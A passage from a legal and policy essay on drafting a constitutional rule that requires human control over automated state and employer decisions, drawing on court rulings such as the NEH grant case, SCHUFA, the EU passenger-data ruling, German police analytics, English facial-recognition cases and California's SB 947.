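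But the opinion sets no such standard. McMahon mentioned the missing review in answer to the argument that ChatGPT was a separate actor. She did not hold that a review would have saved the cancellations, and her reasoning implies that it would not have. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about several of the grants, and she treated his agreement as further evidence of discrimination. She also held that the accuracy of a DEI label didn't matter. In her view, the ratings that NEH staff had made by hand served the same unconstitutional purpose as the ChatGPT answers, and some of the unlawfully cancelled grants had no DEI label at all. Experts who reviewed each application carefully would still have violated the First Amendment if they had cancelled the grants whose viewpoint the government disliked.

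Another passage reads even more like a test of human control. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the NEH, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He tried to save some of the grants but conceded in an email that it was "your decision". DOGE staff then typed his signature on the cancellation letters. McMahon concluded that McDonald had "no meaningful control over the fate of the grants", and that someone who cannot explain why some grants survived does not exercise meaningful authority.

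However, McDonald had lost control to two people, Fox and Cavanaugh, rather than to an AI. The legal problem was that Congress had given the power over grants to the head of the NEH and none to DOGE. The passage is still useful to a drafter because it shows how a court can use emails and testimony to establish who made a decision, regardless of who signed it.

McMahon did not rule on procedural due process, or on the claim that cancelling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute on how federal agencies must act. This second claim came closest to a demand for human judgement, but it was based on a statute rather than the Constitution. Other courts may follow her rule that AI output counts as the government's own, but a district court's decision does not bind them.

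Her order permanently bars the government from giving effect to the cancellations but does not require immediate payment. The First Amendment Encyclopedia, in an entry dated 30 June 2026, reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants. The entry mentions no appeal, but one may have followed, since the entry appeared before the end of the 60 days the federal government normally has to appeal.

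### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's constitution, unlike the US Constitution, gives everyone a right of access to social security. A South African court can therefore examine whether needy people get help, as well as whether the procedure was fair.

In May 2020, the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people with no income and no other grant. According to the legal scholar Gaffley, it pays R370 a month (about US$23), little more than half the food poverty line. New regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the authorities treated its result as final.

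The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Gaffley, although the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. The fall doesn't measure how often the software was wrong, because some of those who lost the grant may not have qualified, and others may never have managed to apply online.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a civil society movement, brought the case. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The bank check could treat any deposit as income, even if it was a loan or money the applicant had received for somebody else. The databases were outdated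 and full of errors, and rejected applicants could appeal only online.

This court went further than the American ones, since it struck down the legal basis for the automated checks. Still, Gaffley does not read the ruling as a ban on automation, and says automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. A clerk with orders to count every deposit as income would have turned away many of the same people. A better definition of income would have helped them, as would an official with the power to accept that a deposit was a loan.

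The government appealed, and the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal when Gaffley wrote. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a High Court order, so applicants may not have benefited from the ruling yet. Gaffley warns that a government victory could set a precedent that puts digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards, unless the case goes on to the Constitutional Court.

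### What an authority may still leave to software

Guarantees of fair procedure, equality and free speech create only part of a duty of human control. They can require notice, reasons and a result that the person affected can check. When people need a payment to live on and dispute the facts, *Goldberg* also requires an impartial decision-maker to hear them before the payments stop. *Loomis* requires a judge to give independent reasons. The other rulings leave authorities considerable room to let software take the action.

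| Ruling | How software could still take the action |
| --- | --- |
| *Goldberg* | It sends a proper notice and stops the payment if the recipient does not ask for a hearing |
| *Mathews* | It assesses the written reply and stops the payment, and a hearing follows later |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | It applies a formula that teachers can check and dismisses those with the lowest scores |
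| *American Council of Learned Societies* | It applies a lawful and neutral criterion on behalf of the official whom Congress authorised |
| South African High Court | It uses a sound definition of income and current data, and people can also apply and appeal offline |

None of the rulings forbids these arrangements merely because no human controls the action. A court might still reject some of them on other grounds, such as a particular system making too many mistakes.

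Another weakness of American due process is that it protects a benefit only if the person has a legal claim to it. In 1996, Congress replaced the main federal welfare programme from *Goldberg* with one whose statute disclaims any individual entitlement. State law may still create an entitlement, but a legislature can weaken the protection with an ordinary statute that changes the terms of the benefit. First-time applicants also have weaker protection than people who already receive payments, so the South Africans whom the software turned away might have had no due process claim in the United States.

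Under equal protection, an American court applies strict scrutiny if an authority sorts people by race or deliberately discriminates, as DOGE did. Software that wrongly rejects members of one group more often will usually escape that scrutiny if nobody intended it. South Africa's constitution also prohibits indirect discrimination, which makes unequal results easier to challenge. Free speech gives little help to a claimant whose benefit stops for reasons unrelated to her speech.

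People also need to know that software was involved before they can object to it. In the NEH case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of generative AI. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and ChatGPT's role emerged only in the roughly 3,700 documents that followed. Most people who lose a benefit do not have lawyers who can fight for such records. A new clause should therefore require the authority to disclose the software's role when it acts and to prove that a human had control, so that the person affected does not have to discover that no one did.

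## What courts require under privacy and data protection

Fair procedure protects people when an authority is about to take something from them. Privacy and data protection apply earlier, as soon as an authority processes information about someone, even if that person never finds out and nothing happens to them. On this basis, European courts have limited what software may do by itself, and some of those limits require a person to act at a particular moment. English judges in cases about police facial recognition cameras were more concerned about the officers than about the software.

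### Software that changes its own rules

A 2018 French law let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, using an exception that Article 22 of the GDPR allows member states to make. Before the law took effect, a group of senators challenged it in the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that an authority that relies solely on an algorithm gives up its power to judge individual cases. They objected even more to self-learning algorithms, because these can revise the rules they apply, so the authority no longer knows the rule behind its decision.

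The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision allowing authorities to make decisions by algorithm alone. The judges reasoned that the algorithm may only apply criteria that the authority has fixed in advance, and that the law attached conditions to its use. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, explain its main features. If a legally protected secret prevents this explanation, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. If she appeals to the authority, it must reconsider without relying only on the algorithm. The algorithm also may not decide alone on the basis of sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, ethnic origin or biometric features.

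The condition about sensitive data can determine whether a person must take part in the original decision. In France, a person would have to take part in deciding on a disability benefit like George Eldridge's, because it depends on medical reports. But software may decide alone on a student grant that depends only on income and distance from home. A person has to review that decision only if the student appeals, perhaps after the term has started.

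The ruling also requires an authority to understand its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it handled a particular case. The judges concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. If the grant software found in old records that students from large families drop out more often, and began to give them fewer points, the authority would be applying a rule that nobody had adopted.

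This ban is narrow. An authority may still use self-revising software as one input to a human decision, or let it decide alone once someone has checked and approved each revision. It is also unclear how much of the protection parliament could repeal, because the Conseil constitutionnel found the safeguards sufficient together without saying which ones the constitution requires. Although the case concerned a data protection statute, the senators' arguments on this point relied on the guarantee of rights in the 1789 Declaration and the prime minister's constitutional power to make regulations, not on privacy.

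The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result on privacy grounds. Under an EU directive, airlines give booking data, such as names, itineraries and means of payment, to a unit in each member state. The unit automatically compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme in 2017. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that Belgian law allowed the organisation to sue without finding an affected passenger, and that the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU court.

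In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive but read it narrowly, in light of the Charter's rights to private life and data protection. The directive calls the criteria for screening passengers "pre-determined". The Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court's second reason, that AI can be so opaque that nobody can understand why a program produced a match, which leaves the passenger without an effective remedy in court.

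The concern about opacity applies to more systems than the ban on self-revision. Many AI models learn during training and stay fixed while in use. Such a model doesn't change its own criteria, so it might satisfy the ban even if nobody can say what its criteria are. It would still raise the concern about opacity and fail to meet the French duty to explain. Approving each new version of a model also achieves little if the approver can't tell what has changed.

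### A person between the match and the action

European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* points out that the directive already required staff to review every match individually by non-automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union turned this brief requirement into a set of duties. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging whether a passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit must keep records of its reviews. The police may not act against someone only because of the automated result and, where appropriate, must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to it.

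One reason for these duties was the number of errors. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of every six people picked out by the automated processing were wrong matches, and cleared them before the police became involved. The court counted a match as wrong when a reviewer had rejected it, so the figure doesn't show whether every rejection was correct. It also doesn't cover mistakes among the matches that reviewers passed on.

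This is the closest any of these rulings comes to requiring a human in the loop. The requirement protects only the people the software picks out, and the court accepted that no human is involved in the comparison for everyone else on the plane. The court was also interpreting a review that the EU legislature had already put into the directive. The judges tied that review so closely to Charter rights that the legislature probably couldn't just delete it, but they did not have to decide this.

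### A reason before the search begins

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to link previously separate databases on one platform and search across them, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). Hesse was already using such software, from the American company Palantir, while Hamburg had not yet started.

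In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis of police data interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data it uses. The court derives this right, broadly a person's right to decide what others do with information about her, from the Basic Law's protection of personality and human dignity. The interference can be serious even if the police already hold all the data lawfully, because linking old records can reveal something new. Someone who once reported a burglary or witnessed a fight may also turn up in the results.

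How serious the interference is depends on the type and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The court was particularly wary of self-learning systems, which can move so far from their original programming that the state may lose control over them. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set hardly any limits on data or method, so they permitted serious interference. The constitution allows serious interference only if a sufficiently identifiable danger threatens something as important as a person's life, and the general aim of preventing crime was not enough. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to amend its own.

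Police officers in Hesse started the searches and read the results themselves, but the court still found the law unconstitutional because it lacked a proper rule about when an officer had enough reason to search. The legislature may let the police search on weaker grounds if the statute restricts the data and excludes the more complex methods. The court did not require a human to make every decision that follows from a search.

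Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court may soon have to consider a similar law. In *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (24 August 2026), the Swiss digital rights organisation Digitale Gesellschaft announced that it and others were filing a complaint against the canton of Zurich's new police law. They object that the police are to use opaque AI systems that merge sensitive data from various sources and derive probabilities about individuals, and that police authorities could exchange personal data without limit. This account of the law comes only from the complainants. The case is almost certainly still pending in early October 2026, since a ruling within six weeks would be exceptionally quick. The court can review the law because it is cantonal. The Swiss constitution requires courts to apply federal statutes even where they conflict with it, so a federal police law with the same content would be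 largely beyond the court's review.

### Why automation calls for stronger safeguards

The principle behind these rulings is that the more automated an interference with someone's rights is, the stronger the safeguards must be. The EU court has said so repeatedly. Verfassungsblog quotes its ruling on copyright filters on online platforms, which says the need for safeguards is "all the greater" if an interference comes from an automated process. The German court reaches a similar result by counting the method of analysis as part of how serious the interference is. The Conseil constitutionnel never states the principle, but the conditions it relied on apply only where software decides alone.

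The principle has a practical basis. An official who searches paper files can read only so many, usually needs some reason to begin, and may stop when a result looks absurd. Nobody had to write these limits into law because they were part of the work. Automation removes them, so the law has to replace them.

This is also why the courts require a person to be involved at different stages. If software can change its own rules, someone has to approve the changes. If its matches are often wrong, someone has to check each one before the police act. And if searching millions of records takes almost no effort, the law must require an officer to justify the search before it starts.

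Human review is not always the stronger safeguard. In one of the English cases, the most important safeguard was that no human looked at the data. More accurate software would also weaken the case for reviewing every match. The concern about opacity would remain, because a passenger who contests a match in court needs reasons that she and the judge can follow, but software that produced accurate and intelligible reasons might one day resolve that concern too.

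### Facial recognition and the officer's discretion

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with images on a police watchlist and alerts an officer when two are similar enough. The first major English ruling on it was *Bridges* (2020), which the High Court summarised and applied in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The claimant in *Bridges* was not on a watchlist, and South Wales Police never stopped him. The Court of Appeal still accepted that scanning his face interfered with his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

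The court called the effect on him negligible, partly because the software almost instantly deleted the data of anyone who did not match, before an officer could see it. It regarded this deletion as crucial. Having an officer examine every passer-by would have made the intrusion worse, so a constitutional clause requiring human review of every automated step could damage the privacy it should protect.

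South Wales Police still lost because its policies did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. This left too much to individual officers, so the interference was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. The continental courts mostly rely on a human as the safeguard, whereas here the court required written rules to limit human discretion. The English courts share part of the continental reasoning, though. They demand more precise rules for more intrusive measures, and in *Bridges* the automated processing was one of the factors that made facial recognition more intrusive than ordinary photography.

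The London case began in February 2024, when Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge. The software wrongly matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The police later settled his claim about the stop. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, also challenged the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024.

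Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy. They reasoned that a power may be broad as long as clear rules prevent officers from using it on a whim. The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect infrastructure or certain public events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Each situation has its own rules about who may be on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, for example, the list may include people suspected of the types of offence common there. An authorising officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, after considering less intrusive methods and the effect on places or events such as a nearby clinic or demonstration. The judges held that these connected rules about purpose, people and place, together with the duty of proportionality, were enough to prevent arbitrary use.

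However, they leave the police a great deal of discretion. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Between a quarter and a half of all such areas qualify, depending on how much these two groups overlap, and the police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres. The watchlist may include anyone wanted by the courts, even if they have no connection with the area. The claimants offered expert evidence that the police could in practice choose almost any busy place in London, but the judges refused to admit it because it did not help them decide a point of law.

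The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) criticises how much this narrow challenge left unanswered. An analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, suggests that the ruling may narrow *Bridges*, although authorities will still have to do more than pay lip service to human rights. The police also wrote the policy themselves and can rewrite it, whereas the German court expected the legislature to set the essential limits by statute.

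### What the officer's check counted for

Under the London policy, specially trained officers compare the two images after an alert and decide whether the match is plausible. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, and it should not by itself be sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. Even so, officers are generally expected to approach the person.

Holgate and Farbey describe the officer's check but do not give it as a reason for upholding the policy. They relied on earlier human decisions, made when officers draw up the watchlist and authorise the deployment. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an officer's check makes facial recognition lawful. Nor does it show that the police could do without one, because the policy included the check and the claimants did not base any argument on it.

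The software was also much more accurate than passenger screening, which may be why nobody put more emphasis on the check. In London, 2.1% of alerts from January to early September 2024 were false, compared with at least five-sixths of the passenger matches. (The comparison is rough, because a false alert misidentifies someone, whereas passenger screening can identify the right person and still be wrong to suspect her.) In the rest of 2024, after the new policy came in, none of the 453 alerts was false. From January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in eight of those cases the police had some contact with the wrong person. The check may have prevented contact in the other four cases, or the police may have been unable to reach those people.

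Thompson's stop, under the earlier policy, shows that a sceptical officer may help little. The officers doubted the match, so they were not showing automation bias, but they left Thompson to resolve their doubts. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had also found that a check by an officer did not satisfy the police's statutory duty to consider equality, partly because people misidentify faces too. The force should have found out whether its software was biased.

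### What privacy adds to fair procedure

HMRC's Child Benefit scheme shows how the two safeguards differ, although neither *Goldberg* nor the passenger ruling governs it. Under *Goldberg*, a family that depended on the money could have had a hearing before its payment stopped. Under the rules for passenger data, a reviewer would have had to check each match between benefit and travel records against clear criteria before HMRC acted on it. With access to payroll records, the reviewer could have cleared many families without their ever knowing about the match. But the Home Office data did not show that the mother from Belfast had come home through Dublin, so she would have needed a chance to tell HMRC herself.

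Privacy law also protects people whom due process can leave unprotected, such as first-time applicants for a benefit and people who walk past a camera. Unlike the American rulings, the French and EU decisions bar certain kinds of software, at least from being the sole basis of a decision or from screening passengers.

The human reviewer doesn't have to meet the person affected or listen to her, and she may never learn that a review took place. Privacy law also offers little help when the software uses hardly any personal data, as when ChatGPT sorted short descriptions of humanities projects. Some of the protection applies only to decisions based solely on software, which tempts authorities to add a clerk who approves everything. The EU court's later SCHUFA ruling on credit scores makes that harder.

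Even together, the two routes seldom require a person to approve a routine decision in advance. The French decision allows full automation when software applies fixed, intelligible rules to non-sensitive data, and few such cases fall under *Goldberg*. Requiring human control over every action that affects rights would therefore change the law most for ordinary grants, allowances and permits, which authorities also have the most reason to automate.

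## Defining which automated actions the rule covers

If a constitution forbade AI systems to take "autonomous actions that violate rights", nobody could apply the rule before an action happened. An action that limits a right does not always violate it, and a court often decides only much later whether it did.

Suppose police software can search the messages on suspects' phones. Every search limits the right to privacy, but it violates that right only if it is disproportionate, for example because the suspicion was weak or a milder measure would have worked. The police may wait years for a ruling on this, as Belgium did after the 2017 challenge to its passenger screening. Until then, someone has to decide which searches need a human. If the software decides, it has to make the judgement about proportionality that was meant for the human. If a court decides afterwards, a clause against automated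 rights violations only forbids what was already unlawful. Adding "unless a human has control" makes the clause worse, because it then seems to permit violations that a human controls.

A Californian employment law signed in September 2026 bars employers from using an automated decision system to violate labour or civil rights laws, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). This adds little, since violating those laws was already illegal. The law also bars employers from relying solely on such a system "when making a disciplinary or termination decision". This second rule is better because a manager can follow it by knowing that a decision is a dismissal, without knowing whether the dismissal is lawful.

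### Naming kinds of action

A constitutional rule can name kinds of action, such as detaining a person, searching her private data, cutting off her income, removing what she has published or denying her a vote, and require human control over all of them, lawful or not. Search warrants already work this way. Where the police need a warrant to search a home, they need it even if the search would have been justified anyway.

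The drawback is that people must also control many lawful actions. In HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, about 9,300 of the closed cases ended without a finding that the family was eligible, and the rule would have applied to those suspensions too. But HMRC could not tell in advance which cases would end this way.

The rule should define an action by its effect on the person. If it mentioned only "terminating" a benefit, suspending the payment or failing to renew it would fall outside the rule, even though the claimant would be just as short of money. For the same reason, the rule should cover refusals and omissions, such as when software fails to send a voter her ballot.

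A list of covered actions is predictable, but it can miss actions that nobody has thought of yet, and adding them later is difficult because a constitution is hard to amend. A general phrase such as "decisions with serious effects" adapts more easily but leaves people unsure which actions it covers. California's law on state agencies combines the two. According to a California Assembly analysis, it defines high-risk systems as those that assist or replace discretionary human decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", and then gives examples, including housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. This combination is probably the best choice for a constitution, because courts can use the examples to judge whether an unlisted action is serious enough to be covered.

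A very broad rule can also fail politically. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the California employment law. He complained that it imposed notification requirements on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

### Severity and reversibility

The rule needs some threshold of severity because constitutional rights can be very broad. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reads the Basic Law as protecting a general freedom of action, and in 1989 it held that this includes riding a horse through the woods. On that reading, a red traffic light limits a constitutional right, so without a threshold the rule could require an official to approve each change of the lights.

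Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that produce legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect someone. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that scholars disagree about what each part of this test covers. The "legal effects" part does little to exclude trivial cases, since even a small parking fine has a legal effect.

Severity should depend on the kind of action and its usual effect, not on the individual affected. A suspended payment may inconvenience one family and leave another without food, and an authority often cannot know which until it asks. If the rule covered only people who would suffer badly, software would again have to make a difficult judgement to determine whether a human was needed.

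The rule should not exempt an action just because the authority can reverse it. Repaying money in June does not undo an eviction in April. Authorities can also describe almost anything as temporary, as HMRC did when it "suspended" Child Benefit. Reversibility can still affect how early a person must step in, because an authority can pay back money but cannot return a month spent in detention or let someone vote in last week's election.

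### Favourable actions

Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. The case for including favourable decisions is that a benefit for one person can be a loss for another. If software gives the last vacant council flat to one family, it refuses everyone else on the waiting list. A building permit can harm the neighbours, and a mistaken release from prison can endanger a victim.

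The argument against requiring human control over favourable decisions is that it delays them. If a student qualifies for an allowance and asks for 300 a month, she gains nothing from waiting three weeks for an official to confirm the software's decision. A sensible compromise would let software grant a request in full if this takes nothing from anyone else. An award of 200 would count as a partial refusal and need human control.

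If software approves all the easy applications under this exemption, officials know that it did not approve any of the files they receive. They may treat this as a reason to refuse, even if the software never recommended refusal.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Germany lets authorities automate decisions when the law leaves them no choice. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (An administrative act is, roughly, an official decision with legal effect in a particular case.)

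Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. The Australian officials gained it when Parliament changed "must" to "may". A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether a condition is met, with only limited review by the courts. Examiners who grade a state examination have such a margin.

The German test misses some decisions that require judgement. For example, an authority must ban a trader from doing business if the facts show that she is unreliable. It has no discretion about the ban, and it has no margin of assessment because courts fully review the finding of unreliability. Read literally, section 35a would allow the legislature to let software make this decision, although people can reasonably disagree about whether someone is reliable. A separate provision for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, allows full automation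 unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and does not mention discretion.

For a constitutional rule, a better test would be whether any step in applying the law, including finding the facts, requires judgement. Ending a payment on a child's eighteenth birthday requires none if everyone agrees on the date. Penalising someone for missing an appointment "without reasonable excuse" does require judgement, even if the penalty itself is fixed. The authority also cannot know whether a person disputes a fact until somebody has asked her, so an exemption for fixed rules should apply only after the authority has told her which facts it relies on and given her time to object.

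Drafters may still want to exclude detention from this exemption. A prison can calculate a release date by a fixed rule, but a wrong date can keep someone in prison weeks too long before she persuades anybody to check it.

### Individual and mass actions

One argument for exempting mass actions is that nobody can consider thousands of people one by one. Another is that many mass actions are really general rules. When parliament raises a fee, it has already exercised human control, and the software just charges the new amount.

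But a mass action can also consist of thousands of separate decisions, each with its own facts. Examples are HMRC's 23,794 suspensions and the removal from the electoral register of everyone who appears to have moved. One mistake in the data harms all these people at once, and removing many eligible voters can change who wins an election.

The number of people affected can matter even when each loss is small. If software wrongly takes 3 euros from each of two million pensioners, they lose 6 million euros in total, but hardly any of them will go to court over 3 euros. A threshold based only on the severity of each loss would exclude this case. An action should therefore never be exempt because it affects many people, and its reach may be a reason to cover it even when the harm to each person is too minor to qualify.

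### When a machine scores and a person decides

All these criteria assume that software takes the action itself. Often it only produces a score, and a person formally decides. A rule limited to fully autonomous actions would be easy to avoid, because an authority could have a clerk sign whatever the software suggests.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely consumers are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. The company disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the banks made the actual decisions.

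The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) examined whether a credit score met each condition of Article 22. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The score was plainly the result of automated processing. To assess its effect, the CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

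Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would lose the protection of Article 22. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not explain a score when it did not know how the score was calculated. The judges also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although it is worded as a right. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it falls under an exception, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the German court to check whether German law provided such an exception.

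The ruling does not specify how strongly a decision must draw on the score. High agreement between scores and decisions is weak evidence of reliance, because a competent loan officer might have refused the same people without seeing any score. Comparing similar applicants on either side of the bank's threshold would give better evidence. If the bank refuses 15% of those just above it and 95% of those just below, the score must explain most of the difference, because the two groups' finances are nearly the same.

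The test's reach is also uncertain when one authority both produces the score and makes the decision. The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved and that the bank lacked the information the woman needed. A benefits agency that scores its own claimants, by contrast, could in principle explain its software. A constitutional rule should expressly cover such an agency, because a claimant is no better protected when the clerk who follows the score works for the agency that produced it.

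### Mobley v. Workday

American litigation over hiring software raises a similar problem under discrimination law. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and every company rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday might count as an employment agency. He then argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* (2024) reports that the court found this plausible in July 2024. If his allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

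Three more applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed their claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on that of its customers. Lin rejected this and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the software uses signs such as medical leave to screen people out. But she dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of racial discrimination and struck out a theory that Workday was itself liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add either. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) reports that in early July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately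 against an earlier ruling on age discrimination.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and the June ruling does not require a human to make hiring decisions. If the plaintiffs win, a supplier will be liable for discriminatory screening, but fair software could still reject people without human involvement. SCHUFA is closer to the constitutional question because Article 22 can prohibit an automated decision even if it is fair and accurate.

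Workday maintains that its software only evaluates applicants and that the employer chooses. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) compares this with Air Canada's defence in 2024, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Montgomery sees both defences as ways of avoiding accountability, because an institution can blame the person in one case and the machine in the next. Public authorities have used both defences too. The US government blamed ChatGPT for sorting the humanities grants, while HMRC insisted that its staff had suspended every payment by hand.

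The constitutional rule should therefore treat an action as automated if software takes it, or if a person takes it while relying heavily on software's output. Officials could still use scores, but the authority would have to show that the official had real control, and her signature alone would not prove that.

### When the rule should bind companies

A company can do several of the listed things to people, such as cutting off someone's income by dismissing her or deleting what she has published. In 2026, a European data protection authority fined an online platform through which people earned money, after 171 of them complained. According to the National Law Review, the platform's software deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no human assessed the cases. The authority found that this violated Article 22, though the company can still appeal.

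It makes little difference to a person who loses her income whether a ministry or a company stopped it. But companies have rights, including freedom of contract, and their customers can often switch to a competitor. Large platforms also delete millions of posts, many of them spam, and in the United States a duty to involve a person in every deletion could conflict with the platform's freedom of speech.

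The case for binding a company is strongest when it acts for the state, as Australia's employment services providers do. It is next strongest when the company controls something people need and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a basic bank account or most of their income. A local shop that uses software to refuse refunds should stay outside the constitutional rule, even if consumer law applies to it.

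California has chosen an ordinary statute, SB 947, which will apply to private and public employers from 1 July 2027. It bans discipline or dismissal based solely on software. Employers who rely "primarily" on software must have a human corroborate the decision, using the data behind the software's output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The employee must receive written notice that the decision was based mainly on software and that a human reviewed the result, and she can ask for a description of her data.

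The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies". But once someone has shown that software played a part in a decision, the statute requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. Putting the burden of proof on the employer is a sensible way to handle an uncertain test, since the employer knows how it reached the decision.

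The law covers few kinds of action. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the version Newsom vetoed would also have covered hiring, promotion, evaluations and job assignments, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. The new law would therefore not cover Mobley's rejected applications, or the closure of a driver's account on a ride-hailing app, at least if the driver counts as a contractor. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed such "deactivation" decisions from the bill while it was in progress, but the word remains in the burden-of-proof clause, apparently by mistake.

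The statute also covers only software that assists or replaces discretionary human decisions, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover a program that automatically dismisses any worker who arrives late five times. A union contract can waive the law if it protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way, and the law has exemptions for certain federal aviation, space and defence requirements. The enacted text has no exception that lets employers leave dismissals to software if the worker consents, although GovBuddy's summary suggests it does.

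### Six actions compared

The table applies the criteria to six invented cases. It assumes that the rule exempts automated actions that follow fixed rules only when nobody disputes the facts, and that it covers decisions in which a person draws strongly on a score.

| Action | Severity | Reversible? | Adverse or favourable? | Fixed rule or judgement? | Individual or mass? | Does the rule apply? |
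| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration software orders a man's detention | Very high | No | Adverse | Judgement about whether he will abscond | Individual | Yes |
| A ministry's software suspends payments to job seekers who missed appointments | High | The money is, but not an eviction | Adverse | Judgement about their excuses | Mass | Yes |
| Election software removes voters who seem to have moved | High | Only until election day | Adverse | Fixed rule, but the address may be wrong | Mass | Yes |
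| Housing software gives the last vacant flat to one family | High for those passed over | Hardly, once the family moves in | Both | Judgement about who needs it most | Individual | Yes, because it refuses the others |
| A warehouse manager dismisses a worker over a low productivity score | High | Partly, if she gets her job back | Adverse | Judgement | Individual | Yes, if the rule binds employers and the manager drew strongly on the score |
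| A traffic light turns red | Trivial | Yes, within minutes | Adverse | Fixed rule | Mass | No |

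## Choosing between approval before, supervision during and review after an action

Once the rule covers an action, the drafter has to decide when a human must be involved. A person can approve each step before it takes effect, watch the system and interrupt it, or reconsider the result afterwards. The choice determines how much harm a person can still prevent.

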